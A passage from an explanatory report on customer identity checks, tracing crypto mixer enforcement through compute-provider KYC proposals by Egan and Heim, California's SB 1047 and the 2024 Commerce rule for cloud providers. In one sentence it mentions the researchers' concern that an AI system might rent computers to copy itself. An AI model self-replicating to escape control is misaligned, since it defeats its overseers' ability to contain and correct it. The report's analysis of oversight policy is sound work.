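The government could still prosecute the developers, as Money Laundering News' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Designation of Tornado Cash Immutable Smart Contracts* (2024) noted soon after the decision: "invariably, people are involved in a technology".

Prosecutors had charged Storm in August 2023 with conspiring to launder money, to run an unlicensed money transmitting business and to violate sanctions. According to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*, prosecutors alleged that he knowingly helped criminals conceal more than $1 billion in stolen cryptocurrency, including hundreds of millions from the Lazarus Group's theft from Ronin, a network used by an online game. They also claimed that he kept operating Tornado Cash after the 2022 sanctions.

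In August 2025 a Manhattan jury convicted Storm of the licensing offence but could not agree on the other two charges. In early 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on those charges in October of that year. Storm had asked the judge to overturn his conviction, arguing that there was not enough evidence, and the judge had not yet ruled when Protos reported the retrial request. His lawyers also made a free speech argument and said that prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place.

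Storm's conviction is in tension with FinCEN's view that distributing software is not money transmission, but it doesn't contradict *Van Loon*, which was about whether anyone could own the pool contracts. Storm's case is about his conduct, and a jury could accept that he had no power over the pools and still find that he helped run a business around them. If the courts uphold the conviction, developers who give up control of one part of a service will have to consider their involvement in the rest.

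Cases against conventional mixers are simpler because the service clearly has an operator, though prosecutors in the Bitcoin Fog case still had to establish who it was. In September 2026 another appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated the mixer. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the court found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough.

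### Two proposals about people outside the exchange

FinCEN also tried to learn more about people who were not customers of any exchange. In December 2020 it proposed requiring banks and money services businesses to keep records of transactions above $3,000, and report those above $10,000, when their customers dealt with someone holding their own keys. National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules* points out that these businesses would have had to collect identifying details about people they had no relationship with. A bank can refuse to open an account until a customer shows a passport, but it has far less influence over a stranger who pays or is paid by that customer.

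In October 2023 FinCEN proposed that banks and other covered firms report transactions involving mixing with a foreign connection. Its definition of mixing included single-use wallets and delays meant to prevent people from matching payments by their timing. Following Nakamoto's advice to use a new address for each payment might have been enough to trigger a report. Coinbase, a large exchange, objected that without a minimum amount, firms would report huge numbers of innocent transactions.

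FinCEN withdrew both proposals on 5 October 2026. According to The Block's *Treasury withdraws crypto mixing rule* (2026), FinCEN's reasons for dropping the mixing rule included the burden on firms and the risk of discouraging legitimate activity, though it still believed that criminals used mixers to obstruct investigators. FinCEN also described the withdrawals as part of the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda. Crypto Valley Journal's *FinCEN abandons its planned crypto travel rule* reports that in March 2026 the Treasury had advised Congress against new restrictions on mixers that never take custody of users' money.

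### Why an operator matters

US authorities had the most success with services that had an identifiable operator. They could require an exchange to register and hand over records, and they could prosecute the people behind e-gold and Bitcoin Fog. But nobody could carry out an order to change Tornado Cash's pools. Success in enforcing identity rules also doesn't show how much crime those rules prevent.

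A data centre is much more like an exchange than a Tornado Cash pool. A company owns or leases the chips, pays for the electricity, bills the customers and can cut them off, so in Willett's terms, someone can unplug the machine. The argument that defeated the Tornado Cash sanctions would therefore be little help to a cloud provider that didn't want to identify its customers.

The exchange knew that Ana had withdrawn bitcoin, but it could follow her later payments only because Bitcoin's ledger is public. No public ledger records who uses rented chips, so a cloud provider that has checked a customer's passport may not know that the customer is reselling the computing time to someone else.

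## The 2023 research proposal and California's 2024 bill

Early in 2023 the British government published a review of the computing power the country would need. Whittlestone, Avin and three colleagues replied in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* that it had missed a chance to consider how to govern the use of that power. They suggested four measures. One was to make providers run "Know Your Customer" checks on anyone using very large amounts of compute to develop AI, much as banks check customers to prevent tax evasion and money laundering. A provider might compare customers with blacklists, or investigate whether its computers could help someone abuse human rights. The researchers expected the checks to affect only a handful of customers. Two of the five worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group, and one at OpenAI.

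The cypherpunks had put their hopes in software, which people can copy and run in any country. Whittlestone and colleagues wanted to regulate computing hardware because it is hard to duplicate, regulators can count it, and a few companies own much of it.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for similar checks in May 2023. In October, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) turned the idea into a detailed scheme for the United States. Janet Egan was at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim, of GovAI, had signed the British submission. That December, they recommended the scheme to BIS in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023). In March 2024, Heim, Egan and colleagues proposed a larger role for providers, who would not only identify customers and keep records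 but also protect developers' secrets, verify what customers said about their work and cut off those who broke the rules.

### The Egan and Heim scheme

Egan and Heim worried that Chinese organisations could rent advanced chips that US export controls stopped them from buying, and US providers had no duty to verify who their customers were. They also worried that future AI models, whoever trained them, might help people carry out cyberattacks or design biological weapons, so the checks would apply to American customers as well as foreign ones.

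The scheme would apply to customers who used more than a set amount of compute. Egan and Heim first suggested the amount used to train leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4. By December they supported 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. They thought this threshold would exclude existing models but include the next generation.

A start-up that rents 12,000 chips for a year, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP after about eight months. Orders this large usually involve negotiations with a sales team, so the provider would normally know from the start that the customer would reach the threshold, and could run the check before signing a contract. If the start-up's needs grew gradually, the provider would track its chip-hours and issue warnings, for example at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. If the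 start-up reached the threshold without completing the check, the provider would cut off its access.

The start-up would have to provide its name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, governing documents and tax number, and list its directors, board members and senior managers. For key staff and each beneficial owner, it would also give a full name, any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and official identity document number. Egan and Heim took their definition of a beneficial owner from a FinCEN rule, which covers anyone who substantially controls a company or owns at least a quarter of it. The provider would compare these details with government registers in the United States and abroad.

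The provider would also ask in general terms what the computing was for and, where relevant, investigate anyone to whom the start-up resold capacity, although those buyers might resell it in turn. The provider would keep monitoring usage after the start-up signed up. If the start-up had said it would run a finished model for its users but its usage looked like training, the provider would reassess it. Egan and Heim also considered that an AI system might try to rent computers to copy itself. Requiring every customer to be a genuine legal entity could stop it.

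Providers would report to the government only those customers that matched a "high-risk" profile. The profile could cover companies on US sanctions lists or on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. It could also cover companies with strong links to a country of concern. Providers might infer such links from a company's owners, its directors' current research posts, its IP addresses or large flows of data to and from that country. Unclear funding would also count, as would a request for far more compute than the leading models of the day had needed.

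Some of these signs are weak evidence. A company whose director still holds a post at a Chinese university could match the profile without having done anything wrong. Providers would also have the same incentive as banks to report too much.

The government would set the threshold with advice from industry, review it regularly and define the high-risk profiles. Egan and Heim wanted a new unit in the Commerce Department that could make spot checks, order a provider to suspend a customer and impose substantial penalties. They based the case for substantial penalties on the history of the Bank Secrecy Act. Regulators did not enforce its reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and many banks failed to comply until the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Egan and Heim also suggested rewards for whistleblowers and guidance on how competing providers could share information without breaking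 antitrust law. In the longer term they wanted an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets anti-money-laundering standards for governments.

They thought much of this could be done under an executive order of January 2021, in which President Trump told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify foreign customers. Providers could then run a light check on everyone that order covered and a thorough one on the largest users. Covering companies that train AI on their own machines would probably require a new order.

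### Why not just limit chip sales?

Egan and Heim considered cloud access easier to control precisely than chip exports. They reasoned that an exporter who has sold 1,000 chips cannot take them back, control who buys them next or see how they are used, and the buyer may combine them with chips from other sellers. A provider that rents out the same 1,000 chips knows how long the customer uses them and can switch off access at any time.

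Heim and Egan also opposed a complete ban on renting cloud computing to Chinese customers, which a member of Congress had proposed in July 2023. They would have restricted only customers on the Entity List whose use exceeded the threshold. They argued that under a ban, American providers would lose business and China would be encouraged to develop its own chips or rent elsewhere, so the US government would learn less about what Chinese companies were doing. They thought the government could wait, because American developers would probably build the next generation of models first. American officials would then be the first to see the dangers and could tighten the rules quickly.

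This works only while the providers are subject to US law. Most large ones were American in 2023, but Heim and Egan admitted that customers might move to less regulated countries and that American companies might transfer foreign data centres to foreign owners. Hughes had called such moves regulatory arbitrage and welcomed them. Heim and Egan instead proposed an international agreement, backed if necessary by a threat to withhold chips from countries that refused to join. The cloud scheme might therefore end up depending on the export controls it was meant to improve on.

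### What the researchers took from banking

Egan and Heim borrowed openly from banking regulation. They listed the main duties that US law gives financial firms, from the customer identification program to reports of suspicious activity, and their scheme has a counterpart to each. They also took the Entity List from export control, along with the idea of requiring a licence to supply anyone on it.

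They acknowledged that the banking model is expensive, citing an estimate that US financial firms spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. But they did not estimate how much crime that spending prevented, which is the weakest part of the case for bank checks. Their scheme could still work better than the banks' because a provider would examine a few very large customers rather than search the payments of millions of small customers for suspicious ones.

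Egan and Heim don't mention Chaum, ecash or the cypherpunks, and Heim and colleagues don't discuss them either. Egan and Heim come closest to that history when they cite the 2016 dispute in which the FBI wanted Apple's help to get into a locked iPhone. They use it as evidence that demands for private data provoke resistance from technology companies and the public.

They nevertheless deal with some of the same objections. They accept May's point that determined people will try to evade a check, and propose ways to catch those who do. They are much less reassuring about Finney's fear that organisations will find new uses for information they already hold. Egan and Heim see it as an advantage that the government could later use the same checks to enforce other rules, such as safety standards for developers. Heim and colleagues imagine providers refusing compute to developers without a licence.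 A cypherpunk would have seen these possible later uses as a reason to oppose the first check, however few people it affected.

### Privacy and burden

Egan and Heim's main answer on privacy is that providers could apply the threshold using the billing records they already keep, without reading a customer's code or data. This addresses concerns about code, but not about the people whose details the provider collects. Home addresses and identity numbers are not billing data, and a provider that held them for the owners of leading AI companies would be an attractive target for thieves and foreign spies. Although Heim and colleagues note that European privacy law protects companies less than individuals, and that most customers above the threshold would be large companies, the beneficial owners of those companies are individuals.

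Heim and colleagues acknowledged a risk of misuse and government overreach. They noted that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. Foreign customers might reasonably worry about a scheme that gave American officials more information. The researchers suggested using confidential computing, in which special hardware prevents the provider from seeing the customer's work, so no government could force the provider to hand it over. This resembles Chaum's design, in which the bank could not reveal a link it had never seen, although confidential computing would protect only the customer's work and not their name.

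Egan and Heim argued that the checks would apply to very few companies, all of them able to afford the paperwork. They cited an estimate that GPT-4 had cost $50 million to train. Banks, by contrast, have to check every customer.

### How many customers would reach the threshold?

An illustrative calculation helps to test that claim. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 40 percent of an H100's peak speed, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. The table shows how long this would take and what it would cost at $2 per chip-hour, with two lower thresholds for comparison.

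| Threshold (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Time on 10,000 chips | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.69 million | 3 days | $1.4 million |
| 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | 29 days | $14 million |
| 10²⁶ | 69 million | 289 days | $139 million |

Heim and Egan's estimate in December 2023 was 48,000 H100s for 60 days, or 69 million chip-hours. At their assumed price of $5 per chip-hour, this would cost about $350 million.

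At $2 an hour per chip, a company that spends $1 million a month on rented chips would need more than eleven years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A university group running 64 chips continuously would need well over a century. Heim and Egan thought fewer than a dozen organisations trained models on this scale, so it was reasonable in 2023 to expect only a handful of such customers.

The threshold also depends on how a rule counts compute. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run, because developers experiment first. A customer might therefore reach 10²⁶ FLOP in total with a final run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A rule would also have to specify when the count resets. Otherwise, a company that ran 1,000 chips continuously would become subject to the rule after about eight years, even if it never trained a large model.

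A provider probably already knows a customer that is about to spend $139 million. Heim and Egan considered the objection that providers already investigate such customers. They replied that some companies do only what the law requires, and that a common rule would give the government consistent reports. The check would be most useful when a front company places the order, but that is also when the provider would find it hardest to identify the real customer.

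### Cheaper training

Computing tends to become cheaper, which increases the number of customers who can reach a fixed threshold. If a new chip did twice as much work for the same hourly price, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $69 million. In 2025 Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that developers would have trained between 45 and 148 models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP each by the end of 2028. One company may train several of these models, so there would be fewer customers than models, but probably more than a handful.

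Better training methods cause the opposite problem. If developers learn to produce the same abilities with a tenth of the compute, a model that once needed 10²⁶ FLOP needs only 10²⁵, which costs $14 million and falls below the threshold for the check. Regulators could lower the threshold, but they would then have to check every other customer who spends that much on computing.

Egan and Heim anticipated this and wanted regulators to adjust the threshold, perhaps lowering it as training methods improved or raising it as society learned to cope with more capable models. They also accepted that the scheme would miss some dangerous models, because specialised models that needed relatively little compute were already raising concerns about biochemical weapons. A fixed number is easy to administer, but regulators would repeatedly have to choose between missing a larger number of dangerous models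 and checking more harmless customers.

### Splitting the work

Customers could also divide their computing among several accounts, much as people divide cash deposits to stay below $10,000. If they used three accounts, each would use about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, too little to trigger even the 50 percent warning. A provider hosting all three could look for shared payment details or traffic between the clusters, but if the accounts were with three different providers, each would see only a third of the work.

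Splitting a training run between providers is harder than splitting a sum of cash, because the chips training a model constantly exchange data, and connections between data centres are usually slower than those inside one. But a developer can train a model at one provider for three months, save the unfinished version and continue at another. Heim and colleagues therefore wanted providers to consider the speed of a customer's computing as well as the total. For example, a rule could cover anyone with a cluster able to reach 10²⁶ FLOP within a year. On the assumptions above, it would apply from the first day to anyone renting about 7,900 chips or more. That would include the developer who planned to move after three months, but also a scientist who needed 8,000 chips for a week.

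Heim and colleagues also argued that a serious developer would need too many providers. They reasoned that each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. Training a model at 10²⁷ FLOP would require more than ten providers to keep each below 10²⁶, and few companies could supply that much capacity in 2024. This argument is persuasive for a model far above the threshold, but a developer training one at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need only two providers.

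Providers could catch such customers by comparing their records. Egan and Heim suggested protecting other customers' privacy with private set intersection, a cryptographic method that finds the names two lists have in common without revealing the rest. Chaum had used cryptography to prevent organisations from linking their files on the same person, whereas this method would help them link files, but only for customers who appeared on more than one list.

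The method fails if the customer uses a different front company with each provider, unless the providers have identified the owner behind all of them. Egan and Heim expected some help from a federal requirement, due to start in January 2024, that companies report their beneficial owners. In August 2026, FinCEN permanently exempted US companies, which removed much of that help.

Heim and Egan also wanted the Commerce Department to collect figures every six months on the amount of compute that providers sold to each region. A sudden rise in orders just below the threshold might suggest that customers were splitting their work. Officials could notice such a rise without knowing any customer's name, but they would need names to find out who was responsible.

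### Developers with their own chips

Customer checks are least useful where the developer owns its chips, as Google does, or has close ties to its provider, as OpenAI had to Microsoft and Anthropic to Amazon in 2024. Heim and colleagues worried that such partners might collude on false reports, because both stood to gain from rapid progress. Egan and Heim left the question of companies' in-house computing for further research. Heim and colleagues suggested direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers, a register of advanced chips and licences for providers. These measures would amount to supervising developers directly. Customer checks would then matter mainly for organisations that can afford to rent a very large cluster but don't own one, and for foreign organisations that aren't allowed to buy the chips.

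### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California came close to making such checks law. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, mainly concerned companies that developed models costing more than $100 million to train (Brice, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, 2024). But it also covered the companies that supplied them with computing power (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024).

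These duties would have fallen on anyone who operated a "computing cluster". According to the official summary in CalMatters' record of the bill, an operator would have needed written procedures for customers who used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. It would also have had to assess whether a prospective customer intended to train one. The federal proposal of January 2024 concerned foreign customers, but the bill would have applied to Americans too. A biotechnology company in San Diego that rented 10,000 chips for ten months to simulate proteins would have faced the same questions as a foreign AI developer.

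ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* lists the information involved, including email address, business purpose, and card and bank account numbers. If the customer paid in cryptocurrency, the operator could record their wallet address. An investigator might then use a public ledger to trace the customer's other payments, as in the earlier example of the translator Ana.

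| | Egan and Heim | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Foreign and domestic, above a compute threshold | Foreign and domestic, if they use enough compute to train a covered model |
| Information collected | Company documents, purpose, directors, key staff and beneficial owners | Identity, business purpose, payment details, email, telephone and IP addresses |
| Records | No fixed period | At least seven years |
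| What the government receives | Reports on high-risk customers | Records on request |
| Power to stop the work | Provider cuts off customers who fail the check or break the rules | Operator must be able to shut down resources used to train an advanced model |

The California State Assembly's committee analysis described the shutdown power as part of the bill's "know your customer" requirements, although the power goes well beyond identifying the customer. An operator may need it in an emergency, but an operator that misjudged what a customer was doing could interrupt months of legitimate work.

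Critics of the March 2024 version objected on privacy grounds that operators would have to collect personal information, keep records for seven years and give them to state officials on request. They also found the officials' role unclear. The privacy objection was the same as Finney's complaint about records that outlast their original purpose, but it concerned very large customers rather than people buying groceries.

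The wider debate was mostly about developers' duties. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the bill would stifle innovation. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, reported strong resistance from Silicon Valley, including from OpenAI. Even so, the state assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9 on 28 August, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

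Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he acknowledged that it covered suppliers of computing power as well as developers. He objected that a law aimed only at large, expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

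His first objection applies equally to the customer checks, which used the same measure of size. It is a good argument against relying on a threshold alone, but a weaker one against checking the largest customers as one measure among several. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which supported the bill, described the veto as a setback for responsible AI development well beyond California in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thought the governor had made the requirements sound more onerous than they were, since the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

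A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53. It kept the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold for developers and required the largest of them to publish their safety policies. It also required reports of serious incidents, protected whistleblowers and revived a plan for a public computing cluster. But it dropped the customer checks and the shutdown requirement. California therefore still relied largely on what developers disclosed about themselves, without the second source of information that Heim and colleagues had hoped cloud providers would be.

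### Support and doubt in 2025 and 2026

After the veto, much of the industry debate moved to chip controls. Microsoft, the most prominent company to ask for customer checks in 2023, urged the Trump administration in February 2025 to drop numerical limits on chip exports to many friendly countries but keep security standards for data centres. This fit Egan and Heim's preference for supervising access, though Microsoft also had a commercial interest in building data centres abroad.

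Nvidia opposed proposals to build location checks or remote shutdown into its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, compared them to the Clipper chip and argued that any hidden means of control would help hackers. His argument about hardware doesn't easily extend to identity checks on cloud customers. A secret way into a chip can weaken every machine that contains it, whereas a thief who stole a provider's customer files could learn who the customers are but would not gain control of their computers.

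People who worried about AI risk disagreed about thresholds. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in February 2025 that developers were beginning to improve their models by letting them compute for longer when answering, as well as by training them more. If so, regulators can infer less about what a model can do from the compute used to train it. Egan and Heim's scheme excluded the compute used to run models.

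The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, thought much stricter limits were necessary. Its draft treaty of November 2025 would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require owners to register clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. At $2 an hour per H100, 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million, so many universities and small companies would come close to the limit. Egan and Heim's argument that the burden falls on a few rich companies would no longer apply.

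AI developers also introduced identity checks for people who use finished models. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document before using some of its most advanced models through its programming interface. In September, Anthropic barred companies that were more than half owned by businesses from China and other places where it doesn't offer its services, which required it to check who owned its customers. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a programme that gave verified security specialists fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. The developers set these rules as conditions of service and had no legal duty to do so. A developer can usually see what a customer asks its model to do, whereas a cloud provider ordinarily can't see the customer's code. But a programmer who spends $20 on a model may have to show a passport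 just as someone who spends millions does, so these checks can reach far more people than the handful Whittlestone and colleagues had in mind.

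## The 2024 US proposed rule for cloud providers

The federal plan to identify cloud customers began as a measure against hackers. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term and two years before Whittlestone and colleagues suggested checks on large users of compute. The order doesn't mention AI. In it, he wrote that foreign hackers were renting servers from American companies to steal trade secrets and sensitive data and to threaten critical infrastructure. By the time investigators could get a legal order for the records, the hackers had often moved to other servers and destroyed the evidence. Foreign resellers made them even harder to trace.

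Trump gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose a rule that would make American IaaS providers verify their foreign customers. He relied on the 1977 sanctions law that OFAC later used against Tornado Cash, and on a national emergency over foreign hacking that President Obama had declared in 2015.

The Department of Commerce missed the deadline. In September 2021, two months late, it issued only a call for comments, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021). It received 21 replies. Many respondents supported keeping records on customers, but some warned that capable hackers would get past any identity check, and others warned that foreign customers would move to foreign providers. Commerce also learned that providers had no common practice, though most asked new customers for little more than an email address and a way to pay.

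President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 added AI to the plan. It told Commerce to make providers report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models, and to make foreign resellers check identities too. In a letter to Congress that day, the White House (2023) placed the new order under the same hacking emergency. This probably explains why the reports were to cover only models "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity", although Egan and Heim also worried about biological weapons. Their scheme appeared in the same month as Biden's order and resembles its cloud provisions, but that doesn't show that the White House borrowed from it, and the identity checks came from the earlier order.

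Commerce combined the two orders in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January. The department accepted comments until 29 April and expected to give providers a year to comply with any final rule.

### Services and people covered

The proposal would cover IaaS in the usual sense, where customers run software of their own choice. Free trials count. So do whole physical machines and shares of one. In its explanation of the text, BIS also included three services that most people wouldn't think of as renting a computer:

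- content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their readers
- proxy services, which relay a user's traffic so that it seems to come from somewhere else
- domain name resolution, which finds the numerical address behind a web address.

Customers often can't run their own software on these services, so it is hard to see how all of them fit the definition. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, complained that the definition had no coherent scope. BIS did exclude companies that only register domain names, because they supply no computing resource.

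Law firms disagreed about how many companies the proposed rule would affect. Wilson Sonsini thought it might cover a comparatively narrow group of the best-known cloud companies, some data centre operators and some services central to how the internet works. Akin predicted in *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024) that it would apply broadly to cloud providers and to anyone who resold their capacity.

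The duties would apply to "US persons" that offer such products, including American resellers. Several companies had argued in 2021 that the order didn't extend to foreign subsidiaries, and BIS agreed. A customer who signed with an American provider's Irish subsidiary might therefore have avoided the check, unless the subsidiary counted as a foreign reseller of its parent's services.

The proposed rule classifies customers as US or foreign persons partly by their location. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone located in the United States. A Chinese student who rents a server while in Boston is a US person, as is an American who lives in Berlin, but a Canadian in Toronto is not. Providers often judge location from an IP address, which a hacker can disguise with a proxy service.

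### A hobbyist in Ohio

If Dan, an American in Ohio, rented a small server for $6 a month to run a game for his friends, his provider would first have to establish that he is a US person.

The proposal is inconsistent about what providers would have to ask American customers. In its explanation of the rule, BIS described a minimum set of data that providers would collect from all customers: name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses they used. But the text of the regulation would require these data only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. For everyone else, each provider would decide what it needed to know to tell whether the customer was American. Akin read the rule as requiring providers to identify the beneficial owners of every account, American or foreign.

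The difference may not have mattered much to Dan. A provider can't find out which customers are foreign without asking all of them for some information, and it would have to use "reasonable due diligence" to check anyone who claimed to be a US person. One provider might accept Dan's card and billing address, while a more cautious one might want his driving licence. After that check, the rest of the rule would no longer apply to his account. BIS asked whether providers should then have to delete such customers' data, but the proposed rule didn't require it.

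Dan could easily lose this light treatment. If he let a friend in Toronto use half the server for $3 a month, he would be reselling computing power to a foreigner. BIS proposed to treat American resellers as providers and refused to exempt small businesses, because hackers could use them to attack larger networks. Read literally, the rule would require Dan to have a written CIP and certify it every year, though he could adopt his provider's by agreement. Commerce surely didn't have him in mind, but the text doesn't clearly exclude him.

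### A start-up in São Paulo

Suppose a Brazilian start-up wants to rent 10,000 chips for 300 days to train a language model. Its founder owns 45 percent of the company, an American investor owns 30 percent, an Indian investor owns 15 percent, and the staff own the remaining 10 percent.

Before opening the account, the provider would obtain the company's name and any trading names, its main place of business, the country under whose law it was formed and the places from which it would use the chips. The provider would also need payment details, an email address, a telephone number and the names of the beneficial owners. Trump's order had also listed national identification numbers. BIS left them out after members of the public said that checking them would be too burdensome, and it decided that providers could verify people without them.

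Like Egan and Heim, the proposed rule defines a beneficial owner as someone with a 25 percent stake or substantial control. The founder qualifies, so the provider would collect and verify his details. The American investor also qualifies, but the provider would mainly need to establish that she is a US person. It could ignore the Indian investor unless he had substantial control. The percentage is easy to apply but also easy to avoid, since five partners with 20 percent each would all fall below it. The provider would then have to judge which of them had substantial control.

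The provider could verify a customer's identity with documents, other evidence or both. It would need "a reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was, the standard banks have followed since 2003. It would also have to decide in advance when to refuse an account, when to allow restricted use while it finished checking, and when to close an account. Honest customers who failed the check would need some way to resolve the problem.

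The provider would keep the records for two years after the start-up closed the account or last used it. That is shorter than the five years for banks or the seven in California's SB 1047, but the two years wouldn't begin while the customer remained active. The provider would also add the IP address and time of each login to the file to keep checking who controlled the account, which for a foreign customer would amount to a log of when and where its staff worked.

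Only employees who needed the records could see them, and the provider could share them with outsiders only where the law allowed. One stated purpose of the rule was to help providers answer requests from law enforcement. Commerce would not automatically receive the names of ordinary foreign customers.

| Customer | Provider collects the full list of details | Provider verifies identity | Provider reports the training of a large model |
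|---|---|---|---|
| American individual | Yes in BIS's explanation, no in the regulation | Only as far as needed to confirm US status | No |
| American company with a foreign owner of 30 percent | For the foreign owner | The foreign owner | Possibly, if the company acts on the owner's behalf |
| Foreign individual | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign company | Yes, including foreign beneficial owners | The company and its foreign beneficial owners | Yes |

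BIS proposed to check every foreign customer, including a Canadian with the same $6 server as Dan, whereas Egan and Heim wanted to check only customers above a compute threshold. Under the BIS proposal, the amount of compute would matter only for the AI training report. Checking everyone makes sense against hackers, who may need only one cheap server. But Egan and Heim's main answer to concerns about privacy and cost was that the checks would affect only a handful of rich companies, and that answer doesn't apply to the BIS proposal.

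### The AI training report

A provider would have to report any transaction with or on behalf of a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in hacking. The listed uses include finding software vulnerabilities, choosing targets, tricking people into giving up passwords or other access, and spreading disinformation.

The definition of such a model starts from the "dual-use foundation model" in Biden's order, which is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and can do many kinds of task. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. Commerce could also include other models with "technical parameters of concern". Providers couldn't easily apply these criteria to a model that didn't exist yet, so Commerce planned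 to publish exact technical conditions later and update them as the technology changed. It mentioned training compute as one possible condition but gave no threshold. Companies therefore had to comment on a reporting duty without knowing how many customers it would cover.

If Commerce had adopted the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in Biden's order, the Brazilian start-up would have narrowly exceeded it, since 10,000 chips take about 289 days to perform that many operations.

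The provider can see how many chips the start-up rents but not what it runs on them, so much depends on what counts as "knowledge". Under the proposal's definition, which comes from export control law, a provider knows something if it is certain or nearly certain of it, or aware of a high probability that it is true. Officials can infer that awareness if the provider consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A provider whose sales staff had discussed the training run with the start-up would clearly have knowledge. One that rented out the chips without asking questions, then watched them run at full load for months, could hardly claim not to know.

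The words "could result" widen the duty further. A large enough rental could always result in a large model, even if the customer says it wants to simulate the weather. On a strict reading, the provider might have to report an order because of its size alone. Commerce probably intended something narrower, since in its examples the provider has agreed to the training or has reason to believe it will happen.

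In one of these examples, an American company invests in a foreign AI developer and pays partly in credits for its own cloud. It must report the deal if it has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train a large model. In another, an American company agrees to train a small model for a foreign client, and must report the deal once it realises during training that the model will meet the technical conditions. In a third, the American company training the model rents space in someone else's data centre. The company must report the deal, rather than the data centre's owner, because it deals with the foreign client.

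If the start-up signed on 1 March, the provider would have to send its report by 16 March. If the start-up bought from a foreign reseller instead, the reseller would have 15 days to tell the provider, and Commerce would have to receive the report by 31 March. If Commerce asked for more information, the provider would have another 15 days to supply it.

In one part of its explanation, BIS described the report as little more than the customer's details and the fact that a training run existed. The regulation asks for considerably more:

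- the start-up's name, address, owners, payment details and IP addresses
- the estimated number of operations in the training run, with start and finish dates
- training practices, including the model of chip
- how the start-up stores its model's weights (another name for the parameters) and controls access to them
- security breaches and insider incidents in the past four years that exposed weights or source code.

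A provider could fill in the payment details from its own files, but it would normally have to ask the start-up about its security history. Commerce estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average, which seems low if the provider has to question the customer first.

Commerce would learn from the report that the start-up planned a training run, who was behind it and how well they protected the resulting model. The start-up would not need permission to train, and the report would not delay the run. An American company training an identical model would not appear in these reports.

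### Resellers, exemptions and special measures

American providers would have to ensure that each of their foreign resellers had its own CIP, and give that CIP to Commerce within ten days of a request. A provider that learned of serious failings would have to end the relationship within 30 days if the reseller didn't fix them. In its explanation of the rule, BIS defined a foreign reseller as someone with an account at an American provider. A company that bought from a reseller and resold the capacity might fall outside that definition, and a hacker could look for such a company.

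Each provider would certify its own programme and those of its resellers every year. It would describe how it verified foreign customers and detected hacking and large training runs. It would also list its resellers and report how many foreign accounts it had been unable to verify, with a date for closing each one. Commerce could audit providers it considered risky. The proposal doesn't require providers to inspect customers' code, but they would be under pressure to monitor customers' machines because they would have to explain every year how they detected training runs.

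A provider could get an exemption from the identity checks by showing that it already had a good system for preventing abuse. It would watch for warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents or odd account activity, and respond by contacting the customer, suspending the account or calling the police. Before granting an exemption, Commerce would consider whether the provider shared data with other companies and voluntarily gave evidence to investigators. An exempt provider would still have to file AI training reports, and Commerce could revoke the exemption at any time.

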